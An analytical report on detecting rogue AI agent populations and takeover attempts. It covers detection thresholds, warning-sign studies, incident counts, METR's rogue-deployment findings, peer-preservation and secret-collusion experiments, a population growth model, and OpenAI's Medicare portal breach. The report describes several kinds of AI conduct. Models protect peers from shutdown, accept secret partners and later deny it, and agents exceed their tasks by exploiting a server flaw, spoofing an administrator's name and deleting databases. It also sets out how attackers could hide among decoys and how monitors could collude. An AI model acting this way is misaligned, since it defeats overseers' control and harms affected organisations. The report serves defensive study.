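With the highest threshold, the defenders miss 40% of real threats instead of 5%, although their work looks much better from day to day because more than a third of their alarms are real. If a takeover attempt can succeed only when nobody notices it in time, the higher miss rate makes it eight times as likely to succeed. The lowest threshold leads to the smallest total loss of the three, even though almost every alarm it produces is false. A takeover would do far more harm than 1,000 investigations, which strengthens the case for a low threshold.

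People can raise a threshold without deciding to. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a task like airport baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but the volunteers had become used to finding nothing and gave up sooner.

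An analyst who spots something suspicious also has to decide whether to alert a leader immediately or wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this decision and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. In the model, the choice depends partly on what the analyst thinks the leader wants. An analyst whose last five warnings about rogue agents were false alarms might reasonably conclude that the leader wants fewer warnings.

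### Attackers who hide in the background or add to it

An attacker can also use ordinary incidents as cover, as Egypt did when it prepared its invasion under the guise of an exercise. The detector in the example catches 95% of real threats because most of them look different from ordinary incidents. If a takeover attempt looked exactly like the work of ordinary rogue agents, the detector would flag it only 1% of the time, the same rate at which it flags ordinary incidents.

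An attacker can also stage incidents to distract people. Suppose it stages 50 fake attacks that the detector is as likely to flag as a real threat. In the quiet world with 100 ordinary incidents, the number of alarms rises from about 2 to about 49. Even though Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked, it needed AI agents to separate harmful actions from apparent decoys.

Decoys are risky in a world without a rogue population, because 50 strange incidents in a month would alarm people and might lead them to the attacker. If there were already thousands of incidents, another 50 would attract little attention, but the attacker would hardly need them. So the population helps an attacker most by providing cover without the attacker having to create decoys, control the other rogue agents, or even communicate with them.

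### The Arcadia Impact study of warning signs

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for ways that outsiders could detect AI systems operating outside human control, using public or partly public information and without help from AI companies or intelligence agencies. They worked through Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. The study came out on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had no confirmed case to test their ideas on and describe their methods as exploratory.

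They considered two threat models. In one, a rogue AI agent escapes from its developer, copies itself and gathers computers and money. In the other, an organisation deploys a misaligned AI system with powerful access, and the system goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example is a defence ministry's logistics system that starts to reroute supplies on its own judgement and gives its supervisors plausible reasons for doing so.

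Bollinger and colleagues then listed 12 traces that such systems might leave, and rated each for how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. The table gives their ratings for six of them. The last column, which is not from the study, covers how each trace would work amid a large rogue population.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Amid a large rogue population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more skill or effort than the apparent goal needs | High | High | Common to many rogue agents, and perhaps absent from a takeover attempt |
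| Transcripts of bad behaviour that users share | High | High | Useful for deployed systems, but rogue agents have no users |
| Traffic to the few providers that run frontier models | Medium | High | Useful if the population runs its own small models |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | Useful for deployed systems |
| Unexpected connections, or copying between computers | Low without regulatory access | High | Mostly a measure of the population itself |
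| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Common to rogue agents that do not imitate people |

The three experts the team asked about behaviour agreed that an AI system's output is the most reliable clue. One said that human attackers are short of time and energy, so they do the minimum. An AI agent might disguise a whole program where a person might disguise only a single function, a thoroughness that people would expect only from a state. The expert also described an agent with the skills of a state going after something trivial.

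This mismatch between skill and goal may be a good way to tell rogue agents from people. OpenAI's agents showed it in July, when they attacked another company over a test score. But in a world with thousands of rogue agents, defenders would already know that most strange attacks came from AI, and would need to know which agents were part of something worse. An AI system trying to take over a government or a power grid would be using great skill for an ambitious goal, so there would be no mismatch. Defenders who relied on this sign might spend their time on the harmless agents and overlook the dangerous one.

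Traffic to the companies that run frontier models, the most capable models available, is a sign that works better with more context. A cybersecurity director told the team that running one of these models takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and sometimes 72 or more, so few organisations can do it. An agent that relies on a frontier model has to send a request to one of those organisations at every step of its reasoning. The director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

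Whether this signal would remain reliable depends on where the rogue population runs its models. The replicators that Anthropic warned about in October would carry small models with them and send no requests to AI providers, so a takeover attempt that needed a frontier model might still stand out in the traffic. If the population instead consisted of agents like OpenClaw, which can use a provider's models, its requests would mix with those of the takeover attempt and of ordinary software developers. The study describes developers' requests as already so common that a high volume proves little.

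Providers can see much more than outsiders can, including who pays for an account and what an agent requests. But watching traffic between companies would not expose a misaligned system that runs inside a provider, or one that an attacker runs on a stolen cluster. The 2026 experiments with open-weight models also weaken the assumption that capable agents need a provider. One of the study's interviewees said that models on computers costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". Such models probably weren't smart enough to run a takeover, but the Qwen model that copied itself across four countries was far smaller than a frontier model.

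AIs copying themselves between computers would be an excellent sign of the first rogue agents. Investigators could look for this copying in public records of internet addresses and security certificates. Once a population existed, the same records could show how large it was and where it was spreading, which would help remove it. But investigators could learn little from these records about whether one group of agents had begun to plan something worse.

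Round-the-clock activity was already the weakest of the 12 traces. Interviewees mentioned an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. But they expected later agents to keep office hours and even pretend to take holidays. Natural selection would push a rogue population toward the same behavior even if no agent planned it, because defenders would remove the most obvious agents first.

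Another expert suggested looking for agents in different departments or organisations that move data at the same time. This is closer to what defenders need, because it looks for signs of coordination. But more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents coordinated in July to pass a test, so defenders would also have to find out the purpose of any coordination they detected.

### What the Loss of Control Observatory has counted

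The best public data on smaller incidents come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from AISI. Its team looks for cases of scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The paper argues that researchers also need real-world evidence because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that would never happen in ordinary use.

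Bollinger and colleagues report 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first. In one incident, a model kept up a deception for months. In another, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code. In a third, a model got around a restriction by deceiving another AI model.

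The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory only counts cases with clear evidence that suggests scheming or related behaviour, but Eastern Eye notes that the incidents include fairly minor rule-breaking.

These figures show that background activity is growing, but they are a poor measure of how fast. They depend on what people choose to post on X, and people may have posted more because they used agents more or because the subject became fashionable. Counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. For example, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in an incident monitor but covers all 300.

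These incidents are not evidence of a rogue population either. Most come from systems that somebody was using at the time, and Bollinger and colleagues stress that the incidents are odd outputs rather than AI systems operating independently. The method would also have missed the most serious event of July, because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test, with no user to share their transcripts.

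The data allow a more realistic base-rate calculation. About 1 transcript in 260 contained an incident. If the invented detector read all 183,000, it would catch about 660 of the incidents and wrongly flag about 1,820 other transcripts, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be real. People could check 2,500 alarms over six months. But they would then have hundreds of real incidents, and they would face the base-rate problem again in trying to tell which of those was an early sign of a takeover attempt.

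At about ten a day, the July incidents are still few enough for a small team to read, so having too many cases is mostly a future problem, at least for this source. A rogue population that doubled within days could change that before anyone had hired more staff.

### How small incidents could help

Frequent small incidents might make a graver threat easier to notice, because analysts would get practice. Bollinger and colleagues also expect that more AI systems in use will leave more signs for investigators to find. One of their interviewees, who had worked on security detection, described attempts to flag odd behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better, and people need examples to write them.

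Incidents would also provide a baseline. Security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, because they only need to stop it, so there are few records to compare a new case with. A steady supply of rogue agents would give them a reason to start keeping such records. Similarly, email providers have become very good at blocking spam largely because they see so much of it.

Spam filters are an encouraging example, but they learn from millions of examples of spam. A rogue population would provide thousands of examples of ordinary rogue agents and none of a takeover attempt, so analysts would become skilled at recognising the ordinary agents. By October 1973, Israeli analysts were familiar with Egyptian military exercises, which helped Egypt because its planners knew what the Israelis had learned to ignore.

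Data on rogue agents' normal behaviour would also go out of date. If the agents switched to a new open-weight model every few months, their normal behaviour would change each time, and analysts might mistake a real change in the threat for the effect of another upgrade.

Incidents can also bring in funding. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the AI industry the most useful single step, and one interviewee said that even the expert teams that detect deepfakes were "hanging on by a thread". The events of summer 2026 got attention, and IST called for policymakers and AI developers to keep watching such incidents, but attention has not yet solved the problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, while the ability to detect loss of control has fallen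 behind what AI can do.

Small incidents can also raise the level on formal warning scales. On the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 1 means researchers have seen signs of trouble only in the laboratory, and isolated incidents in real use are enough to reach Level 2. The scale worked as intended in summer 2026, but a permanent rogue population could keep it at a raised level for years. The US government had this problem with the colour-coded terrorism alerts it introduced in 2002. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and officials dropped the system in 2011 after most people had stopped paying attention.

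On balance, small incidents probably help while they are rare enough to investigate individually, as the July count still is. They become harmful when they multiply faster than defenders' ability to rule them out. In the base-rate example, a hundredfold increase in incidents requires a hundredfold reduction in the false-alarm rate to keep the share of real alarms the same, and practice alone is unlikely to achieve that.

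Airports insert fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures so that screeners see threats often enough to keep looking, and so that managers learn how many threats the screeners miss. People who monitor rogue agents could do the same with staged signs of a takeover attempt, as long as someone kept a reliable record of which signs were fake.

Defenders could also look for the precise intelligence that Dahl recommends. OpenAI's agents planned the July attack in plain-language messages that staff could have read. Defenders would learn more from one such message than from thousands of odd traffic patterns, just as the navy's codebreakers learned more from one message about fresh water than from months of reports on ship movements. Defenders would have to find where the agents were talking before the agents learned to encrypt their messages.

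## Experiments and models on whether AI agents would help one another

The agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 all belonged to one company. A rogue AI population might also contact AI systems that other organisations use, some of which could be misaligned. A misaligned deployed system has access to its operator's data and software, and staff trust it, but the operator can watch it and shut it down. Nobody supervises rogue agents, and they may have computers, money and accounts, but they would struggle to get into a well-defended organisation.

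Each could therefore supply what the other needs. The deployed system could pass on passwords or ignore signs of a break-in. The rogue agents could run programs for it where its operator cannot see them, or keep a copy of it running after a shutdown. This is the alliance hypothesis. Nobody has observed such an alliance, so the evidence comes from separate tests of the things it would require.

### What a deployed system could do without help

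METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives a baseline for what a misaligned deployed system could do alone. METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

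The motive was mundane, as companies train models to complete tasks, or at least to seem to. Models often have a limited computing budget, and getting more computing power makes them more likely to succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older OpenAI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Claude searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that one instead. This is a small precedent for a deployed system getting help from an outside AI, though anyone could use the free model and Claude gave nothing in return. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

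David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude, found that an agent might be able to use the permissions employees give it to start enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a frontier model. Stealing the model's weights would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to them.

METR expected larger deployments to fail because the models were much better at engineering than at stealth. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. A rogue deployment would also leave traces in cloud logs, billing records and the agents' own transcripts, and one inconsistency could expose it. Rein estimated Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within days, or at most weeks,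 and could then undo most of what Claude had done.

A rogue population could fix only some of these weaknesses. It could give the deployed system somewhere to keep running after a shutdown, and computing power that would not appear on the company's bills. But it probably could not supply better judgement, since its agents would be running models no better than those METR tested. Much of its computing power might also be unsuitable, because hijacked TV boxes could hardly run a frontier model.

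METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings from early 2026 may understate what newer models could do alone.

### Experiments on protecting other models

An alliance would require AI systems to help each other without being told to. In early 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown, which they call peer preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that all seven models tested protected other models at significant rates. They were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

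Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that held the agent's weights. If it did the job properly, the other agent would be shut down. In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. In another, it had to move only recent files off a server that was about to be shut down, and the agent's weights were in an older file. The researchers looked for inflated scores, changes to the shutdown settings, unauthorised copying of weights, and models that followed the rules only when they thought someone was watching. They also varied how well the two agents had worked together, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

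*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, by another team, repeats part of the study with five of the models, running each combination 50 times. It confirms that models favoured the other agent, generally more so when the two had worked well together. The rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some of Gemini 3 Flash's results differed by more than 20. Gemini's results also changed when Potter's team reran the original set-up. More reasoning made Gemini more protective, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

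The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the level of protection for the human did not differ significantly from that for the AI. This weakens the case that AIs would ally out of loyalty to one another. A deployed system that protects whoever it has worked well with would have more reason to side with its human colleagues than with a rogue agent it had never met.

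The presence of another AI may still change how a model behaves. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about their own shutdown, with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

The experimenters may have produced some of this behaviour. They invented the company, made another agent's survival depend on the model's answer, and supplied a history of friendly cooperation. Earlier experiments give some reason to suspect this, although they tested whether models resist their own shutdown rather than whether they protect another agent. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the resistance vanished once the researchers told the models explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority. When writing its risk report, METR also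 put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment.

Unclear instructions can't explain all of the misaligned behaviour, though. The replication team used an AI classifier on Kimi K2.5's reasoning and found that in 99% of the transcripts with misaligned behaviour, the model noticed a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason to go ahead. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Open refusal is still a problem for the operator, but it would be of little use to rogue agents that needed secret help.

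The July attack is evidence that doesn't depend on role-play, because most of the agents on the message board joined in without human instructions. But these agents had similar tasks and worked for the same organization, and most ran on the same model. A rogue agent seeking help from a company's accounting software would have none of these advantages.

### Secret partnerships in games

Strangers are more likely to cooperate if both gain from it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept a secret partner in four-player games. In one game, Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's bluffs. The experimenters offered a player a private channel to a partner of its choice and told it that the channel was unfair to the others. The partner also had to agree.

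Ten of the twelve models accepted every time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the experimenters described the same channel neutrally, without calling it unfair, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude 100%. Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models, with these results for the private channel:

| Model | Accepted an offer described as unfair | Accepted a neutral offer | Accepted a neutral offer when told an evaluator could see | Later denied accepting, when the observer could not check |
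|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |

The wording of an offer often mattered more than what was offered, and a rogue agent looking for a partner would be unlikely to describe its proposal as unfair. The last column is based on only 15 acceptances per model, all of neutral offers. It suggests that a deployed system might falsely deny contact with rogue agents if investigators asked. No model denied accepting the private channel when the observer could check the record, so system records would be a better guide than the model's own account. Claude Sonnet 5's denials are hard to interpret because it also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone.

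One model that refuses can block many partnerships. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered secret strategic hints for two partners to share. GPT-4.1 accepted every time, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to a partnership. An organisation that used models from several companies might get similar protection if at least one of the models reliably refused.

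Accepting a secret partner in a bluffing game is much less drastic than betraying an operator. The game rewarded winning, and the experimenters had told the players to maximise their survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although the eight open-weight models behaved as before. The experiment is stronger evidence that models will accept a useful offer from another AI than that they would seek one out.

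### How one ally could change a population's growth

Even if alliances were rare, a single one could matter a great deal to a rogue population close to dying out. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models how such a population grows or shrinks. The model counts both new agents and existing systems that start to take part as joining the population, so a deployed system that began to recruit or launch agents for the population would count as a member.

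They begin with agents that work separately. In each round, which lasts a time τ, every one of the N agents tries to add members. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ members on average. Over the same round, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders find them or their accounts expire. The population therefore changes at the rate

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

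It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, however many agents there are.

Now suppose the agents cooperate on one attempt per round. The chance of success, p(N), depends on how many of them there are, and a success adds κ members for every existing member:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. A larger population can search further, but each extra step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the benefit of more agents diminishes. This leads to

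p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which happens at the size

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

A population smaller than N* dies out and a larger one keeps growing, even if the agents in both are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

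In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20% to break even, and β is 0.035. The threshold is

16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463 agents.

Suppose a deployed system helps the population avoid a quarter of its losses. The break-even success rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the threshold becomes

16 × (0.90/0.85)^(1/0.035) ≈ 82 agents.

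A population of 200 is below the first threshold but above the second. If κ is 1, the population would shrink by about 2.4% a round without help and grow by about 2.6% with it. After about 23 rounds with help, it would pass 463 and could then grow without the ally. If each round took an hour, as the slowest replications in Palisade's experiment did, those 23 rounds would take about a day. Rein expected a rogue Claude to last longer than that before Anthropic caught it.

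Few systems could prevent a quarter of a population's losses, however. One that handled security for a cloud company might manage it if many of the rogue agents ran on that company's servers. If the agents ran on TV boxes in thousands of homes, no single system could protect so many of them. An ally elsewhere could instead launch 300 new agents on its operator's computers, which would immediately take a population of 200 past the threshold. But the operator could remove all 300 at once, which would return the population to 200.

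The threshold moves so much, and is very hard to estimate, because the formula raises a ratio to the power of 1/β, which is about 29 in this example. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to GPT-5.6 Sol's results on a benchmark of software exploits, using groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the model reasoned. Across that range, the threshold in the example without an ally falls from about 1,780 agents to 88. Even this range may be wrong, because the benchmark did not test whether agents could add members to a population.

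The model also leaves out some limits on a population's growth. It assumes that agents share work efficiently, that they never run short of computers, and that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one. In practice, defenders would probably try harder as the population grew. OpenAI's agents also often got in each other's way. When Crawley and Tanaka add severe congestion to the example, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents.

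The model keeps the mix of agents the same as the population grows, so it can represent one member with unusual access only by changing the other numbers, as above. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. They also assume that the agents cooperate, but the alliance hypothesis needs evidence that they would.

### Why an alliance might fail

A deployed system and a rogue population could both oppose human oversight and still have incompatible goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of the same model that had conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and deployed malicious code, some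 of it disguised as another copy's work.

Many of these conflicts ended peacefully. In 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a truce, sometimes after one had locked the others out. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended the conflict by force or left it unresolved. Newer models may therefore also be better at finding terms that suit a rogue agent. But agents that reached a truce often cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, which a rogue agent would not want from an ally.

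Any agreement would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. If a deployed system handed over a password in return for a promise of computing power, the rogue agents could take the password and break the promise. Repeated dealings can make promises more reliable. In Liar's Bar, which ran for 50 games in a row, about 74% of the secret messages contained a pact not to challenge the partner, and the partners' rate of challenges fell from 98% to 31%. The partners could see each other's play and benefited from continuing to cooperate. A deployed system would find it harder to check what rogue agents did on computers it could not see.

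The supposed ally might also be an investigator. Suppose a deployed system gains 10 by contacting a genuine ally and loses 100 by contacting an investigator. Making contact is then worthwhile only if the ally is more than 100/110, or about 91%, likely to be genuine. Investigators could deter such a system by sending more than one fake offer for every ten real ones.

Traps deter only systems that anticipate them, and METR found that models were poor at anticipating opponents. A system that did not anticipate traps would be more likely to fall into one, which would also help investigators. Claude Sonnet 5 already refused every secret tool when the experimenters mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see its decision. This suggests that the possibility of observation can deter some models, but it also means that tests may miss how those models would act when they detect no sign of observation.

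Contact puts both sides at risk of discovery. Each message creates a record on the deployed system's network and another wherever the rogue agents are running. If each exchange had a 5% chance of exposing the deployed system, 20 exchanges would have a 64% chance of exposing it. Defenders would already be hunting for the rogue population, so a single seized machine could reveal unsuspected allies. In July, an outside storage account similarly helped lead OpenAI to its own agents.

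### Whether copies of one model would cooperate more easily

Copies of one model might avoid some of these problems, because they could share goals and predict each other's choices without exchanging messages. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a project. In another, competing sellers running on Claude matched each other's prices to the penny after the experimenters stopped them from communicating directly. If two copies each decided to leave useful files in the same obvious place, they could help each other without making promises or sending anything an investigator would recognise as a message.

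But similarity does not guarantee cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. The three copies with conflicting programming tasks also fought, because their instructions gave them different goals. To cooperate reliably, copies would have to share a goal that they kept whatever tasks their operators gave them. The experiments on protecting other agents give only weak evidence of such a goal, since the models protected humans to a similar extent.

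Rogue agents would also have to run the same model as the deployed system. A population that grew as in Palisade's experiment would consist of open-weight models, even if a Claude or GPT agent started it, and its most likely allies would be the same open-weight models running in ordinary businesses. METR's estimate that a company would catch a rogue deployment within weeks is less reassuring for those businesses, because it was based on a leading AI company with people and software looking for this problem.

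Inside AI companies, the greater concern is that one copy of a model might not report another's misbehaviour. The companies mostly use their own models to monitor their agents, partly because it is difficult to get permission to use a competitor's. They can test these monitors by mixing invented cases of misbehaviour with real activity. A monitor that cannot tell the invented cases from real ones has to report both or risk failing the test. According to 80,000 Hours, the companies were not yet doing this on a large scale in May 2026 because they mostly did not consider collusion a problem.

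A deployed system could also help rogue agents without knowing it. Anthropic tested how well models choose a route when one of their four sources sometimes lies. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the source lied often, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A rogue agent could exploit this weakness by posing as a customer or a colleague's assistant and making an ordinary-looking request. Such help is more likely than a deliberate alliance, because it requires only a system that is too trusting. The system doesn't need secret goals, and the rogue agent doesn't have to reveal its own.

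## The Australian Medicare portal incident and trust in legitimate AI agents

An organisation worried about rogue agents posing as a colleague's assistant can refuse to deal with any agent it doesn't know. If many organisations do this, they will also shut out agents that work properly, including some they might need in an emergency. In September 2026, an incident involving an AI agent at an Australian government website damaged the government's trust in a leading AI company, and people outside the investigation could not easily find out what the agent had done.

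### What happened at the portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model that was still in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public files from a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

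OpenAI had found the incident by 12 August while reviewing records of past agent runs. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. In the transcript, *Press conference* (2026), he said the agent had been blocked repeatedly and "didn't accept no for an answer". He called the situation unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had reported the breach. Albanese also said investigators had no evidence so far that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

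### Whether it was a hack

The day after Albanese's announcement, Alexander Martin's *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) reported that the agent might not have needed to break in. His news site, The Record, had examined old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive. The code sent anyone who asked for Medicare statistics to a guest entrance that required no password. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term" and that he could not see why an agent reading a website deserved so much attention.

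At that point neither OpenAI nor the government had explained the agent's method. ABC News in Australia later obtained OpenAI's 10 September email, which gives more detail.

| What Albanese described | Innocent explanation from the archived code | What OpenAI told Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got round blocks | The site sent every visitor to an open guest entrance | The model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, with no account or password |
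| It reached non-public files | A public script already revealed internal file names | It read parts of internal program files and settings, and obtained a list of files |
| It wrote files to the server | The portal saved an image whenever a visitor requested a chart | It created a small test file and read it back |

OpenAI's email and the archived code both indicate that the agent needed no password. But the agent made the server carry out instructions, which an ordinary visitor does not do, and the file involved was a test file, not a chart. Services Australia's security staff also confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The agent therefore probably exploited a real flaw in a website that was already too open. The doubts were reasonable in September, but the claim that the agent only read a website is now hard to defend.

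Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that swarms of agents linked to OpenAI had tried real attack techniques on other sites in May and June, including the Australian health institute and a university library in New Mexico. One technique was SQL injection, which hides database commands in seemingly harmless text sent to a website. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

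The damage at the portal was small. OpenAI found no sign that its model had seen patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept access to the server. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published the agent's logs. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

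The government blamed "a rogue AI agent". The agent was at most a borderline case of a rogue AI, because it ran on the computers of OpenAI, whose staff could have stopped it at any time if they had noticed.

### How often agents cause harm by mistake

News reports usually describe the harm an agent did but seldom establish why it happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the reported causes with a system called ROGUE-AI. The system rebuilds an incident on offline computers, gives AI agents the same task, and checks whether they do the same damage. It then repeats the test in a control version that differs only in lacking the reported cause.

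In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the control version, the agent's tests use a temporary database. If agents destroy the data only when the database is shared, the sharing probably caused the loss.

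Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. The five current models in the main tests, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, caused the harm at least once in 57 replications, or 53%. The researchers reproduced most of the rest by using older or weaker models, allowing longer runs, or adding details that the original reports had left out.

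Each of the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of its runs, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. Every test recreates a situation in which an agent had already failed, so these rates do not measure how often agents fail at ordinary work.

The researchers also catalogued who was to blame, and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused harm outside research. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to approve. These two groups, about 61% of the total, are the clearest cases of ordinary mistakes. Some of the other incidents without an attacker were less innocent. In 10 the agent went beyond its task to reach a goal, and in 7 it broke an explicit rule. AI models assigned these labels, but one of the researchers checked 30 incidents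 from the wider catalogue and agreed with the labels every time.

The Medicare incident fits best with the cases of agents going beyond their task. In the replication, the agent's browser held a saved login that opened a restricted part of a statistics portal. The five models used it in 14 of 15 runs and never entered the restricted area in 30 control runs. But OpenAI's email describes a different method, which needed no account. The replication is therefore weak evidence about what happened in June, though it is good evidence that ordinary agents will go past a barrier when there is an easy way around it.

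### How distrust spreads from one agent to others

After the Medicare incident, Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security argued that if OpenAI could not see what its own agent was doing, other organisations should assume they can't see what theirs are doing without dedicated monitoring (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He was generalising from one incident to other companies' agents.

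People seem to make this leap more readily with AI than with humans. In 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported experiments in which participants read about a mistake in a government service, such as a wrongly calculated disability benefit. Participants generalised an AI system's mistake to another state's AI system more than they generalised a human official's mistake to another official, and they tended to see AI systems as all alike.

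ROGUE-AI partly justifies extending distrust of one developer's agents to another's. Differences between the replications accounted for 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, and differences between the five models for only 2%. A company that switched from OpenAI's agents to a competitor's for the same job might therefore gain little. But the same result is also a reason not to generalise from one kind of work to another. An agent that deletes a database when the tests are badly set up may still be very good at reading security logs.

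A website has even less information, because it sees only an agent's requests. Some agents also pretend to be people. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in 2026 to use as a message board. They created an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's by replacing one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. A website that turns away only visitors that admit to being AI agents will exclude honest agents and let in those that pose as people.

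### The market for lemons

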